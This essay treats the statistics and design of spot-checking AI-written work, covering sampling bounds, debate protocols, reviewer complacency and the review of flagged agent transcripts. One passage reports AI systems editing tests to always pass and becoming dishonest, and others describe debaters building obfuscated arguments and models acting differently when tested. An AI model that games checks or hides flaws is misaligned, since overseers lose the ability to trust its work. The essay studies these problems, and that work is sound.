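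| Errors in the 20 claims | Clean result after 5 checks | After 10 checks | After 15 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 55% | 24% | 5% |
| 4 | 28% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 5% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Most errors that still give a clean result at least 5% of the time | 8 | 3 | 2 |

If a reviewer checks 5 of 20 claims and finds no errors, they still can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that 8 of the 15 unchecked claims are wrong. A single error is the hardest to find, and the reviewer would have to check 19 of the 20 claims to have a 95% chance of finding it.

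### The rule of three

In a very long report, or a large collection of reports, removing the checked parts hardly changes the error rate p among the rest. The chance that k random checks all pass is then (1 − p)^k. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

1. Set (1 − p)^k = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms, which gives k × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
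3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/k.

If you check n randomly chosen parts and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean checks, the bound is about 1%. The rule is too rough for 5 checks, where it gives 60%. Solving (1 − p)^5 = 0.05 for the error rate p gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. It takes 59 clean checks to bring the bound down to 5%.

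The bound means that 5 clean checks would be unusual if the error rate were above 45%, not that there is a 95% chance the rate is below 45%. A reviewer who has seen many similar briefs can reasonably expect far fewer errors, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier briefs, not the 5 checks.

### Checks chosen for convenience

These bounds hold only if every part had the same chance of being picked. If the reviewer opens 5 of the 10 easy figures and both errors are among the causal claims, the check will come back clean every time, instead of 55% of the time. At the 95% level, that clean result rules out only the possibility of four or more errors among the figures.

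AI models can make far more errors on hard work than on easy work. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial services. Every model copied fixed details out of fund documents with 100% accuracy. When the models reconciled an account balance with a list of transactions, their accuracy averaged 80%, and one model scored only 32%. That model's accuracy over all six kinds of work was 93%. A reviewer who checked five of its copied details would have found them all correct and seen no sign of its reconciliation errors.

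Some reviewers check the most doubtful claims first. If they are right about which claims are doubtful, finding no errors is stronger evidence than a clean random sample would be, because the remaining claims are less likely than average to be wrong. The AI's stated confidence was a poor guide to which claims to doubt when Ahuja's models summarised real fund filings. It scored 0.52 at separating correct statements from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

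### Checkers who miss errors

The formulas also assume that a reviewer who opens the source for a wrong claim always notices the error. If they notice only 60% of the time, the brief with two errors passes 5 random checks 72% of the time, and the upper bound for a large population rises from 45% to 75%. If they notice less than 45% of the time, 5 clean checks can't rule out even a 100% error rate, because the reviewer would have more than a 5% chance of passing 5 wrong claims in a row.

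More checks can make up for a reviewer who is sometimes careless, but not for one who shares the author's mistake. One of Ahuja's tests asked models to classify a client under European financial rules. The client's figures fell below every threshold, but the answer key treated them as meeting the thresholds. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja's automatic checks all passed, including one that recalculated the statistics with separate code. Ahuja found the mistake only after noticing a result that looked implausible.

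### Errors that come together

Errors in AI-written text often cluster, but the calculation for a single brief still holds as long as the reviewer picks each claim separately at random, because the formula uses the number of errors and not their location.

When errors are clustered, a reviewer who checks neighbouring claims is more likely to miss all of them than one who checks claims at random. Suppose the brief has four sections of five claims each, and a misread source has caused four errors in one section. Checking five claims picked at random would miss all four errors 28% of the time, while checking all five claims in one randomly picked section would miss them 75% of the time.

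It also matters when a reviewer combines checks from several briefs to estimate how often an AI system errs. Because of shared causes of error, a second claim from a brief adds less information than a claim from a new one. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

**Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r**

Here m is the number of claims checked in each brief, and r is the correlation between claims in the same brief, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent checks. For example, a reviewer might check 5 claims in each of 20 briefs and find all 100 correct.

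| Correlation within a brief | Design effect | Independent checks | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.09 (implied by Beta(9, 1)) | 1.36 | 73 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33 | 9% |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 14% |

The upper bounds are approximate because the design effect describes the precision of an average, not the chance of a clean result. They still show why it helps to spread checks across more briefs. With a correlation of 0.09, checking every claim in 5 briefs would also take 100 checks but provide only as much information as about 37 independent ones.

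### What the list of parts leaves out

A reviewer can spot-check only what an output contains. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates two kinds of error in AI-written legal documents. An error of commission, such as an invented case or a misquoted ruling, is in the text, and a reader can compare it with the record. An error of omission is something missing, such as a binding decision the document never mentions, and a reviewer could open every source in the document without learning of it. Williams concludes that the only way to find omissions is to do the work again.

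A reviewer can partly check for omissions by picking items from a list that the AI did not write, such as a register of clinical trials, and looking for each one in the brief. If 5 trials picked at random from a long list of relevant ones all appear, the upper bound on the share missing is again 45%. This method needs a reliable list, which many subjects don't have.

Errors can also lie in how parts fit together. Two claims may each look reasonable beside their sources and still contradict each other. Checking 5 of 20 claims covers only 10 of the 190 possible pairs, or about 5%. In other cases, every part is correct and the fault is in how the author chose them. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI system that calculates hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then writes about the most surprising one. Every number in such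 a paper could be right, but the conclusion would still be unsafe because some surprising result was almost certain to turn up by chance.

### One document or a stream of documents

Williams also raises a more basic objection to statistics about AI-written documents. Lawyers already use statistics to judge software that searches a fixed collection of files for those relevant to a case. They can count the files, check a sample and estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. A generated document, Williams argues, is "a particular writing, not a sample from a space of writings". A finding about one document doesn't carry over to others, and a court will judge the filing in front of it rather than the tool's average performance.

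The objection rests on confusing two kinds of sampling. When a reviewer picks 5 of the brief's 20 claims at random, the 20 claims are a fixed collection, just like the files. The randomness comes from the reviewer's choice, so the 55% figure holds for any 20-claim brief with two errors, even if the brief is unique and regardless of how the AI system wrote it.

By contrast, a firm that checks a sample of the documents a tool produces learns how often the tool goes wrong. It can apply that rate to the next document only if the same process produced it. The objection is stronger here. Williams describes a lawyer who has used a tool many times to summarise short documents and then uses it to draft arguments from a larger set of long ones. The earlier successes may be little evidence that the tool will do the new task well. The company behind the tool may also have changed the model without changing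 its name.

Even when the process is the same, an error rate doesn't identify which documents have errors. Suppose a firm checks 59 drafts in full and finds them all sound. It can put the share of faulty drafts below 5%, with 95% confidence, but it still doesn't know whether draft 60 is faulty. A reviewer can use the rate as a starting estimate of the chance that it is, then raise or lower that estimate after checking some of the draft's claims.

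Williams still sees a use for such rates and asks computer scientists to measure how often legal AI tools fail at each task. A lawyer needs those figures to decide where to look, but they can't replace checking every citation when one invented case could lead to a penalty. A random check of 5 citations isn't enough either, because it would miss a single invented case among 20 three times out of four.

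### Authors who respond to checks

The statistics so far treat the errors as fixed before the reviewer starts, but an author who expects checks may put errors in different places. Economists have studied this in workers, and the best-known result comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). In the paper's model, an employer can measure one of a worker's tasks but not another. In one of its examples, tests can measure pupils' basic skills, but nobody can measure curiosity or creative thinking well enough to base a teacher's pay on it.

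A worker puts more effort into a task until the reward for doing a little more is no longer worth the extra effort. Suppose an hour of work is equally hard on the worker whichever of two tasks it goes to. If the measured task earns a bonus and the other earns nothing, the worker will spend every hour on the measured task. To keep some effort on the unmeasured task, the employer has to remove the bonus.

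Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose punctuality the customer can measure, but whose attention to detail they can't. They prove that if the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time. The proof assumes the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus.

The result changes when the two tasks help each other. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus for the measured task rises and falls with:

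**B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂**

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, and it can fall to zero even when the measurement is perfect. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

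AI developers create a similar situation when they train a model on work they only partly check. Training strengthens whatever raised the score. If graders check the figures in a brief but never the causal claims, only the figures affect the score. The causal claims might still improve if the model gets its figures right by reading its sources more carefully. But they might get worse if the model can do only a limited amount of reasoning and uses more of it on the figures.

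Picking claims at random removes some of the problem, since every claim then has the same chance of affecting the score. But claims that the graders can't judge stay unmeasured no matter how often the graders pick them.

Random checks can also discourage deliberate errors that they would usually miss. An author who deliberately makes one of 20 claims false will get it past 5 random checks 75% of the time. But if the penalty for being caught is more than three times the gain from getting away with it, the author does better on average by leaving the false claim out.

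An author may also interfere with the check itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. AI systems have done much the same in training. Li and colleagues describe 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which AI systems were given programming tasks with slightly faulty set-ups and often edited the tests to always pass instead of solving the problem. In some cases the systems went on to behave dishonestly and harmfully in settings unrelated to code.

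That is good evidence that training can teach a model to satisfy a check without doing the work. It is weaker evidence that unchecked parts get worse. To test that, researchers would have to train a model while checking only some parts of its work, then measure the accuracy of the other parts. Ahuja found hints of a milder effect without any training. When the tools had to quote their sources, state their confidence and reread their own answers, the share of quotations that appeared in the source, which a reviewer can easily confirm, rose from 90% to 95%. Accuracy, which is what the reviewer wants to know, went from 96% to 95%, a change that could be chance.

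### Letting an opponent choose the step

A reviewer who can check only one claim will learn more if someone who wants the brief to fail picks the claim. This is the idea behind AI safety via debate, in which one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges the point they disagree on.

A reviewer who starts with a Beta(9, 1) prior puts the chance that all 20 claims in a brief are correct at 31%. An opponent compares every claim with its source and names the one most likely to be wrong. Suppose that when the brief contains an error, the named claim is wrong 80% of the time. The reviewer checks that claim against its source and finds it correct. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the whole brief is correct rises to 0.31/(0.31 + 0.69 × 0.2), or about 69%. Checking five random claims and finding them all correct would have raised it only to 48%.

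The gain depends on how reliably the opponent finds errors. If it names a wrong claim only 30% of the time when there is one, the same result raises the chance to 39%.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could narrow a dispute about a large change to a computer program. The attacker claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The defender explains step by step why the value is right. The attacker picks one step, a call to a library of ready-made code, and says that the library doesn't behave that way. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can check which version is running in a minute, without understanding the rest of the program.

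In theory, a judge can decide a debate about a long computation by reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits (0s and 1s) the judge must read. One side writes down the result of every step, and the other either accepts them all or points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that step, its result and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps. If one of those million steps were wrong, checking five at random would have about a 5 in a million chance of finding it.

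### Arguments that hide their flaws

That proof assumes both sides have unlimited computing power, so the attacker can always find the faulty step. Real opponents have limited computing power and can't always find it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that participants in trial debates could often support a false answer with an argument whose fatal error nobody could find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

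Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that a computer can quickly show is not prime but that is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any factors picks a value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to reject this trick. They had more trouble with physics questions, where they could construct misleading arguments for every question they studied and saw no reliable way to tell these from honest ones.

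In their recipe, the debater starts with a false answer and looks for a smaller claim that would support it, sounds reasonable, and has about an even chance of being true. The debater asserts this claim, then defends it the same way, again and again. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Questioning the debater doesn't help, because they may not know which assumptions are false.

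In a long argument, every step a judge checks will be right if the argument is honest, but almost every step will also be right if it is dishonest. Suppose 3 steps out of 10,000 are wrong. A judge who checks 100 at random has a 3% chance of finding one. An opponent's failure to find a flaw doesn't mean much either, because the opponent would probably have failed even if there were one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only when random search would be likely to find a flaw, either because the argument is small enough to search or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws.

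Honest debaters also faced a dishonest one who made only true claims but arranged them to give a false impression. This problem had a simpler fix, which was to let the debaters also argue about whether the claims support the answer, so that a judge could check that link as well as the individual claims.

### Replies to the problem

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the attacker no longer has to find the flaw:

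1. The prover, who defends an answer, splits it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this on the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

If the prover has hidden a flaw that neither side can find, the estimator can give many of the claims low probabilities. The prover then loses because it can't show that any particular probability is wrong.

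A correct argument can also lose in this way. If an answer needs 20 independent claims to be true and the estimator gives each one a 95% chance, the answer has only a 36% chance of being right. The proof therefore applies to an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. For a computer program, the prover might supply so many tests that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single one. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects even a correct answer. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in how the original version's main theorem defined stability.

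Li and colleagues, who include three of the people who found that error, have since designed a simpler protocol that brings back random checks. Suppose an AI system says that a claim is true because most correct published papers, two-thirds of them, support it. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so the system has misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those it listed as support. An opponent who opens one of the listed papers at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a false statement, and opening 11 raises that minimum to about 96%.

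Now suppose the system says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. One misrepresented paper would reverse the majority, and an opponent would have to open all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new protocol, the opponent can win the debate by pointing out that the argument is this sensitive.

The measure of this sensitivity, ρ, is 4 in the two-thirds example. An opponent who samples correctly has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving to a false claim at each level, and so at least a 1/ρ^d chance of reaching one after d levels. If each claim splits into 99 others over three levels and ρ = 4, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching a false answer. The full argument would have 970,299 claims at the bottom level. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it consults human judgement but assumes nothing about how people reach their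 answers.

The newer protocol's guarantee is stronger than the one from 2025. Honest play wins on every question, whatever the other side does, whereas the earlier guarantee held on average and required the estimator to adapt to the prover. But neither protocol finds a lone hidden flaw in a delicate argument. Both reject such arguments, much as Barnes and Christiano's conclusion would suggest. If the brief's conclusion fails when any one of its 20 claims is wrong, ρ is 20, and the author would need a sturdier argument for it.

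Training models to debate this way has not worked yet. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to act as prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text. The smallest model's accuracy as an estimator stayed at around 60%, and the prover's claims often had little to do with the answer they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the debate's incentives and the way models learn, and say that scale isn't the only cause. Their results can't rule out scale as the only cause, since the models were all far weaker than current ones and the prover hardly changed during training. They also didn't test hidden flaws, so we don't yet know whether the method would resist them in practice.

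### Proofs that spread an error

The other way to make one check more informative is to change how the author writes the work. Sudan explains in *Probabilistically checkable proofs* that, by the PCP theorem, an author can rewrite any formal proof so that a reader who checks a few randomly chosen bits for consistency will very probably notice if the proof is wrong. The number of bits stays the same however long the proof is.

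A simplified version shows how a single error can be spread across many checks. Suppose a proof is a string of 0s and 1s that must satisfy 1,000 conditions, each specifying whether the sum of certain bits must be odd or even, and it breaks one of them. A reader who tests one condition at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the error. If the reader instead tosses a coin for each condition and adds together those that come up heads, the combined condition fails whenever it includes the broken one, which happens half the time. Five such tests would catch the error with a probability of 31/32, or about 97%.

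Testing a combined condition would normally mean reading a large part of the proof. The author avoids this by writing down the sum for every possible set of bits in advance, so the reader only has to look up the one they need. The reader also compares a few randomly chosen sums to confirm that all the sums in the table come from the same string. The table would be impossibly long for a real proof, so the full theorem uses much more compact encodings.

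None of this works on a brief written in ordinary English, because the method needs a formal language in which every step either follows from earlier ones or doesn't. No encoding can show whether a source supports a causal claim. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which a single AI system proves to a checker that it correctly carried out a long procedure that includes some human judgements. Earlier work had shown that no such method can cover every procedure, but the paper constructs one for procedures whose result stays the same when a small share of the human answers change. People make mistakes, so a result that a few wrong answers could overturn would be unreliable anyway. An author can make a procedure more robust by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer, but people then have more questions to answer.

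## How should spot checks be designed if checking changes the checker?

Sampling theory covers what a reviewer can infer about the claims they didn't check. But the reviewer usually reads those claims too, at least quickly, and catches some of the errors in them. If checking a few claims makes that reading less careful, the reviewer will catch more errors in the checked claims but fewer in the rest.

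### When a spot check loses more than it gains

The detection rates in this example are invented for illustration. A brief has 20 claims, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, so it contains 2 errors on average. A reviewer who skims the whole brief catches 40% of errors, or 0.8 on average. Suppose the reviewer instead checks 5 randomly chosen claims against their sources, catching 95% of the errors in those claims, and skims the other 15.

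1. The 5 checked claims contain 0.5 errors on average, and the reviewer catches 0.475.
2. The other 15 contain 1.5 errors. If skimming still catches 40% of them, the reviewer catches another 0.6, which makes 1.075 in total.
3. Skimming alone caught 0.8, so the spot check does net harm only if the reviewer catches fewer than 0.325 of those 1.5 errors. That means a skimming rate below about 22%.

More generally, let f be the share of claims checked, d the detection rate for checked claims and s the usual detection rate for skimming. The spot check does net harm if the skimming rate falls by more than:

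**f × (d − s) / (1 − f)**

The error rate is not in the formula because it affects the gain and the loss equally.

| Claims checked out of 20 | Errors caught if skimming stays at 40% | Skimming rate below which the check does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.91 | 34% |
| 5 | 1.08 | 22% |
| 8 | 1.24 | 3% |
| 9 | 1.30 | None, the check always helps |

The benefit of a very small check is the most easily outweighed by less careful reading of everything else. A reviewer who checks one claim and then skims the rest slightly less carefully, catching 36% of errors instead of 40%, would have done better to skip the check.

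The visual search experiments give a rough idea of how far skimming might fall. In the forest scenes, untrained participants found about a sixth fewer hard faces when an easy one was present. The same proportional drop would lower a 40% skimming rate to 33%. The drop among radiologists who did the same task would lower it to 29%. The largest drop, in detecting cancers that an AI had failed to mark on mammograms, would lower it to 22%, almost exactly the threshold for 5 checks. The experiments suggest that checking 5 claims would usually help, but checking 1 could easily do harm. They are an imperfect guide because confirming a correct claim may distract a reviewer less than finding a target or relying on software.

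A reviewer who skims well also has more to lose from spot checks. If they normally catch 70% of errors by reading alone, the threshold for 5 checks is 62%, so the benefit disappears if their catch rate on the unchecked parts falls by just over 8 points.

### The cost in time

Suppose checking a claim takes 10 minutes and skimming one takes 1 minute. Checking 5 claims instead of skimming them adds 45 minutes to the review. If the reviewer skims the other claims as well as before, they catch an extra 0.275 errors, or one for every 164 added minutes. If the share of errors they catch by skimming falls to 30%, each extra error takes 360 added minutes to catch, and at 25% it takes 900.

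Lijo calls this kind of figure the break-even defect cost. A slower but more accurate way of working is worthwhile only if an escaped error takes longer than that to fix. If the fix takes 600 minutes, as in Lijo's example, 5 checks are worth the time only while skimming catches at least 27% of errors. Spot checks can therefore stop being worth the time before they start to do net harm.

When a reviewer has a fixed hour, checking 5 claims cuts the time for each of the others from three minutes to 40 seconds. If three minutes of reading catches 40% of errors, the steady-search formula in Lijo's model implies that 40 seconds catches about 11%. The spot check would then do net harm even if the reviewer's trust never changed. The formula probably understates the value of spot checks, though, because a reviewer who never opens the source won't catch a misquoted figure by rereading the claim.

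Real reviewers seem to become more lenient when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after some promotions. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

### Deciding in advance what a failed check means

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer skims the other 15 claims whatever the check finds. Suppose they instead decide beforehand to check every claim if they find an error in the first 5. They will find at least one about 39% of the time, and will then catch 95% of the errors in the other 15, or 1.425 on average.

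The first 5 checks and the occasional full check together catch 1.03 errors per brief, more than the 0.8 caught by skimming alone, so under this rule the spot check can't do net harm even if the reviewer stops skimming altogether. The rule adds an average of 53 minutes per brief. It works even better when errors cluster, because the briefs that fail the first check then have the most errors left to find.

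However, the reviewer has to keep to the rule, and the arithmetic can't ensure that. Someone who finds a wrong figure at the end of a long day may dismiss it as an isolated slip.

### Options and how directly anyone has tested them

The table lists seven other ways to limit the damage. None of the evidence in it comes from people spot-checking an AI-written document, so all seven are untested for this purpose.

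| Option | Purpose | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pick claims at random once the output is final | Keep the author and reviewer from steering the check towards easy claims | Sampling theory |
| Sample within each kind of claim | Cover the kinds of claim where errors are more common | Uneven accuracy of AI models across tasks |
| Have one person check and another accept | Let someone who didn't do the checks judge the rest | Research on shared inspection, partly unfavourable |
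| Hide earlier results from later reviewers | Keep their judgements independent | Records from over a million breast screenings |
| Report a bound for the unchecked claims | Stop readers from assuming that the rest is fine | Mathematics, but no tests on readers |
| Plant known errors | Measure how many errors skimming catches | Airport screening and laboratory testing |
| Explain how an aid fails | Reduce over-reliance | Three laboratory experiments with mixed results |

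### Choosing what to check

Random selection only works properly if the author can't predict it, so the passages to check should be chosen after the output is final. It may also help to wait until the reviewer has read the whole brief, so that the result of the check can't affect that reading.

Some evidence from medical imaging supports this order. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, describe earlier work by Kunar in which people missed fewer cancers when the software's marks appeared after they had examined the mammogram than when the marks appeared alongside it. But a reviewer who knows that a spot check is coming may only skim on the first reading, much as people in Du-Crow and colleagues' study did when they expected marks.

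Purely random selection can also miss the claims that matter most. If half of the 20 claims are figures and half are causal claims, about 15% of random samples of 5 will contain at most one causal claim. Suppose 5% of the figures and 15% of the causal claims are wrong, which keeps the expected number of errors at 2. Which claims are checked then affects how much worse a reader's skimming of the unchecked claims can get before the check does net harm.

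| The 5 claims checked | Expected errors among them | Skimming rate below which the check does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 figures | 0.25 | 32% |
| 5 picked at random | 0.50 | 22% |
| 1 figure and 4 causal claims | 0.65 | 14% |
| 5 causal claims | 0.75 | 7% |

Sampling within each type of claim lets the reviewer check more of the riskier type while still checking some of the other. The claims must first be sorted correctly, and software may not do that reliably. The automatic checker in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* handled claims that could be checked against the data but failed to flag one that needed judgement about context.

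Checks that measure the error rate and checks that find errors need different samples. US states keep the two apart when they review food benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Each month, a state draws a random sample of households, and auditors examine those cases in depth to estimate how much the state overpays or underpays. Some states also have experienced staff check selected applications to correct mistakes before the state pays benefits. Picking the riskiest cases is an advantage in this second kind of review.

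In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated several ways of choosing applications to check. Chohlas-Wood assumed that searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there, while checking a specific problem flagged by AI takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. Choosing cases by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags.

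In the combined method, reviewers check only the flags in a case, so the simulation already counts unflagged errors in those cases as missed. But it holds detection rates constant, which assumes that a reviewer who has just dismissed ten false flags checks the next one as carefully as the first. If reviewers become less careful as they work, the simulation overstates how many errors they correct.

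The reviewer could check 3 random claims and the 2 most doubtful ones in each brief, and use only the random ones to estimate the error rate. Three random checks provide very little information about a single brief, but 50 briefs would provide 150 of them.

### Separating the check from the decision

A manager might ask one person to check 5 of a brief's 20 claims and another to read the brief and decide whether to accept it. The second person would read the other 15 claims without having spent an hour on sources, but might make less effort because somebody else has already checked. This would be social loafing, which Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) define in *Lean back or lean in?* as putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone.

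*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes earlier experiments in which people were more likely to loaf when their partner performed well. Researchers found no loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and a poor one could lead people to work harder. A colleague who reports that 5 out of 5 claims are correct looks reliable, so when two people split the checking, the second may put in less effort if they see the first person's result before they start.

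The second person could instead read the brief without knowing the result. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared these two arrangements using records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English screening centres, where two readers examine each mammogram. When the first reader had recalled a woman for further tests, the second was more likely to do the same if they could see that decision. When second readers couldn't see the first reader's decision, the odds that a woman was recalled were about 8% lower, and 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% when they could. The cancer detection rate did not clearly differ.

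This suggests that hiding results makes judgements more independent, but not that it catches more cancers. Also, readers in the study conformed to an alarm, whereas the worry about spot checks is that people will conform to reassurance. Independent readers also disagree more often, so somebody has to settle the disagreements, as the screening centres did through arbitration.

Hiding results from an AI reviewer is easy, because a new session can start without them. Hiding them may also work better than giving a warning. Liu and Gao describe ALIBI, a study of AI systems looking for security flaws. Separating the code from unverifiable comments protected those systems better than telling them to distrust the comments. A similar instruction did little for Lijo's AI reviewers. However, Liu and Gao also cite a test of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on the most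 advanced models, so some models may not need this protection.

Never telling the second person the result of the check would waste evidence, since finding 5 claims correct justifies a little more trust in the other 15. They could record their own view of the 15 claims first, then see the result and revise, so that the result doesn't affect how they read the claims.

### Reporting the unchecked part

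A short note could accompany the brief: "We checked 5 of the 20 claims, chosen at random, and found no errors. We can't rule out 8 errors in the other 15." Unlike a green tick, this note would show the manager how many errors might remain.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, propose reporting a different number, the predictive value of a pass, which is the chance that a whole document is reliable given that a random check found nothing wrong. They built documents from claims whose accuracy was already known. Half of the documents were fully reliable, and in one test each of the others had 2 false or unsupported claims.

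With 5 checks per document, increasing the length from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of documents that passed from 61% to 94%. But the chance that a passing document was reliable fell from 82% to 53%, barely above the 50% before any check. An author can therefore make a document more likely to pass by padding it with correct claims, without fixing any errors.

Keeping the predictive value at 80% takes 5 checks for 10 claims, 10 for 20 and 40 for 80. Bańka and Chudziak recommend doing more checks on longer documents or limiting document length. Careless skimming also matters more in longer documents. With 5 checks of 80 claims and the detection rates used earlier, a fall of less than 4 points in the skimming rate cancels the benefit.

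These warnings could make people too suspicious. "We can't rule out 8 errors" gives an upper bound, but a manager might take it as an estimate and throw away a good brief. *Beyond fabrication* found that most of the numbers its automatic checker couldn't certify were traceable to a source. A fair report would give the expected error rate as well as the upper bound.

### Measuring the damage with planted errors

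The unknown in the net-benefit model is how many errors reviewers catch by skimming after a spot check. An organisation can measure this by planting errors among the unchecked claims and counting how many the reviewers find. To tell a catch rate of 40% from one of 22% with reasonable confidence, it would need about 100 planted errors in reviews with a spot check and another 100 in reviews without one. It must remove the planted errors before anyone uses the brief.

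Other fields already use test cases with known answers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays. American clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't.

Planted errors might also make reviewers more careful. Kunar and Watson describe a well-established finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and a reviewer who expects planted errors has more to find. This helps in practice, but a test that uses planted errors can overstate how well reviewers do without them. Pistillo and colleagues warn that both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

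The kind of error planted also matters, because an organisation that plants only conspicuous errors will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch overall. In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers with one to nine lookups caught 89% of errors in which a figure belonged to another company, because that left a visible duplicate in the draft. They caught between 44% and 67% of errors of other kinds.

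A planned review procedure also needs a test on fresh cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use one set of cases to choose a rule for sending AI work to human reviewers, then test that rule unchanged on another set. They tried this on 750 clinical audit cases, with questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Two AI systems had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

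Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much checking a system needs. Replaying saved cases can test rules like these. Planting errors in live reviews can reveal whether reviewers become careless, which a replay can't.

### Telling reviewers how an aid fails

Kunar and Watson tested whether a warning reduces over-reliance on software that marks suspicious areas in mammograms with a red box. In each of three experiments, 40 people without medical training looked for cancers. When there was a cancer, the box was in the right place 60% of the time, in the wrong place 20% of the time and absent otherwise. Half of the participants read about the software's benefits and half about its drawbacks.

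In the first experiment, participants got a mild warning that the boxes were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly. It made no detectable difference to missed cancers or false alarms.

The second experiment used a much stronger warning. It told people that the boxes were often incorrect and to ignore them, while the other group was told that the boxes were accurate and to use them. When a box was in the wrong place, people who got the warning missed fewer cancers (by 0.69 standard deviations) and raised fewer false alarms (by 0.72). When the box was correct, they missed no more cancers than the other group. The evidence for the first two differences is fairly weak (p = 0.04 and p = 0.03), though a combined measure of how well people told cancers from normal tissue improved more clearly.

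In the third experiment, only 10% of images contained a cancer, instead of half. The strong warning again reduced false alarms when a box was wrong, by 0.96 standard deviations, but it no longer detectably reduced missed cancers. This result is the most relevant to a brief in which 10% of claims are wrong, and it is discouraging because missed errors are the main concern there.

Every group in these experiments received a message for or against the software, so some of the difference in the second experiment may come from the encouragement to use the boxes rather than the warning. People who received the strong warning still relied on the boxes to some extent.

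A reviewer needs a more specific message than "ignore the check", because the check contains some information. From a message like "These 5 checks covered only copied figures, and this system's errors are mostly in its causal claims", the reviewer can learn where to read more carefully. Nobody in these experiments received such a warning.

### Fifty transcripts out of 100,000

AI companies now depend on people checking a small part of a very large amount of AI work. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collected what the companies had disclosed by November 2026 about the AI agents they use internally. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50. The disclosures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding sessions went to people for review.

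AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before people read a selection of what remains, so Anthropic's 50 transcripts are not a random sample. This selection makes sense for finding serious problems. If 10 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts showed serious misbehaviour, 50 random picks a week would turn up one of them about every four years.

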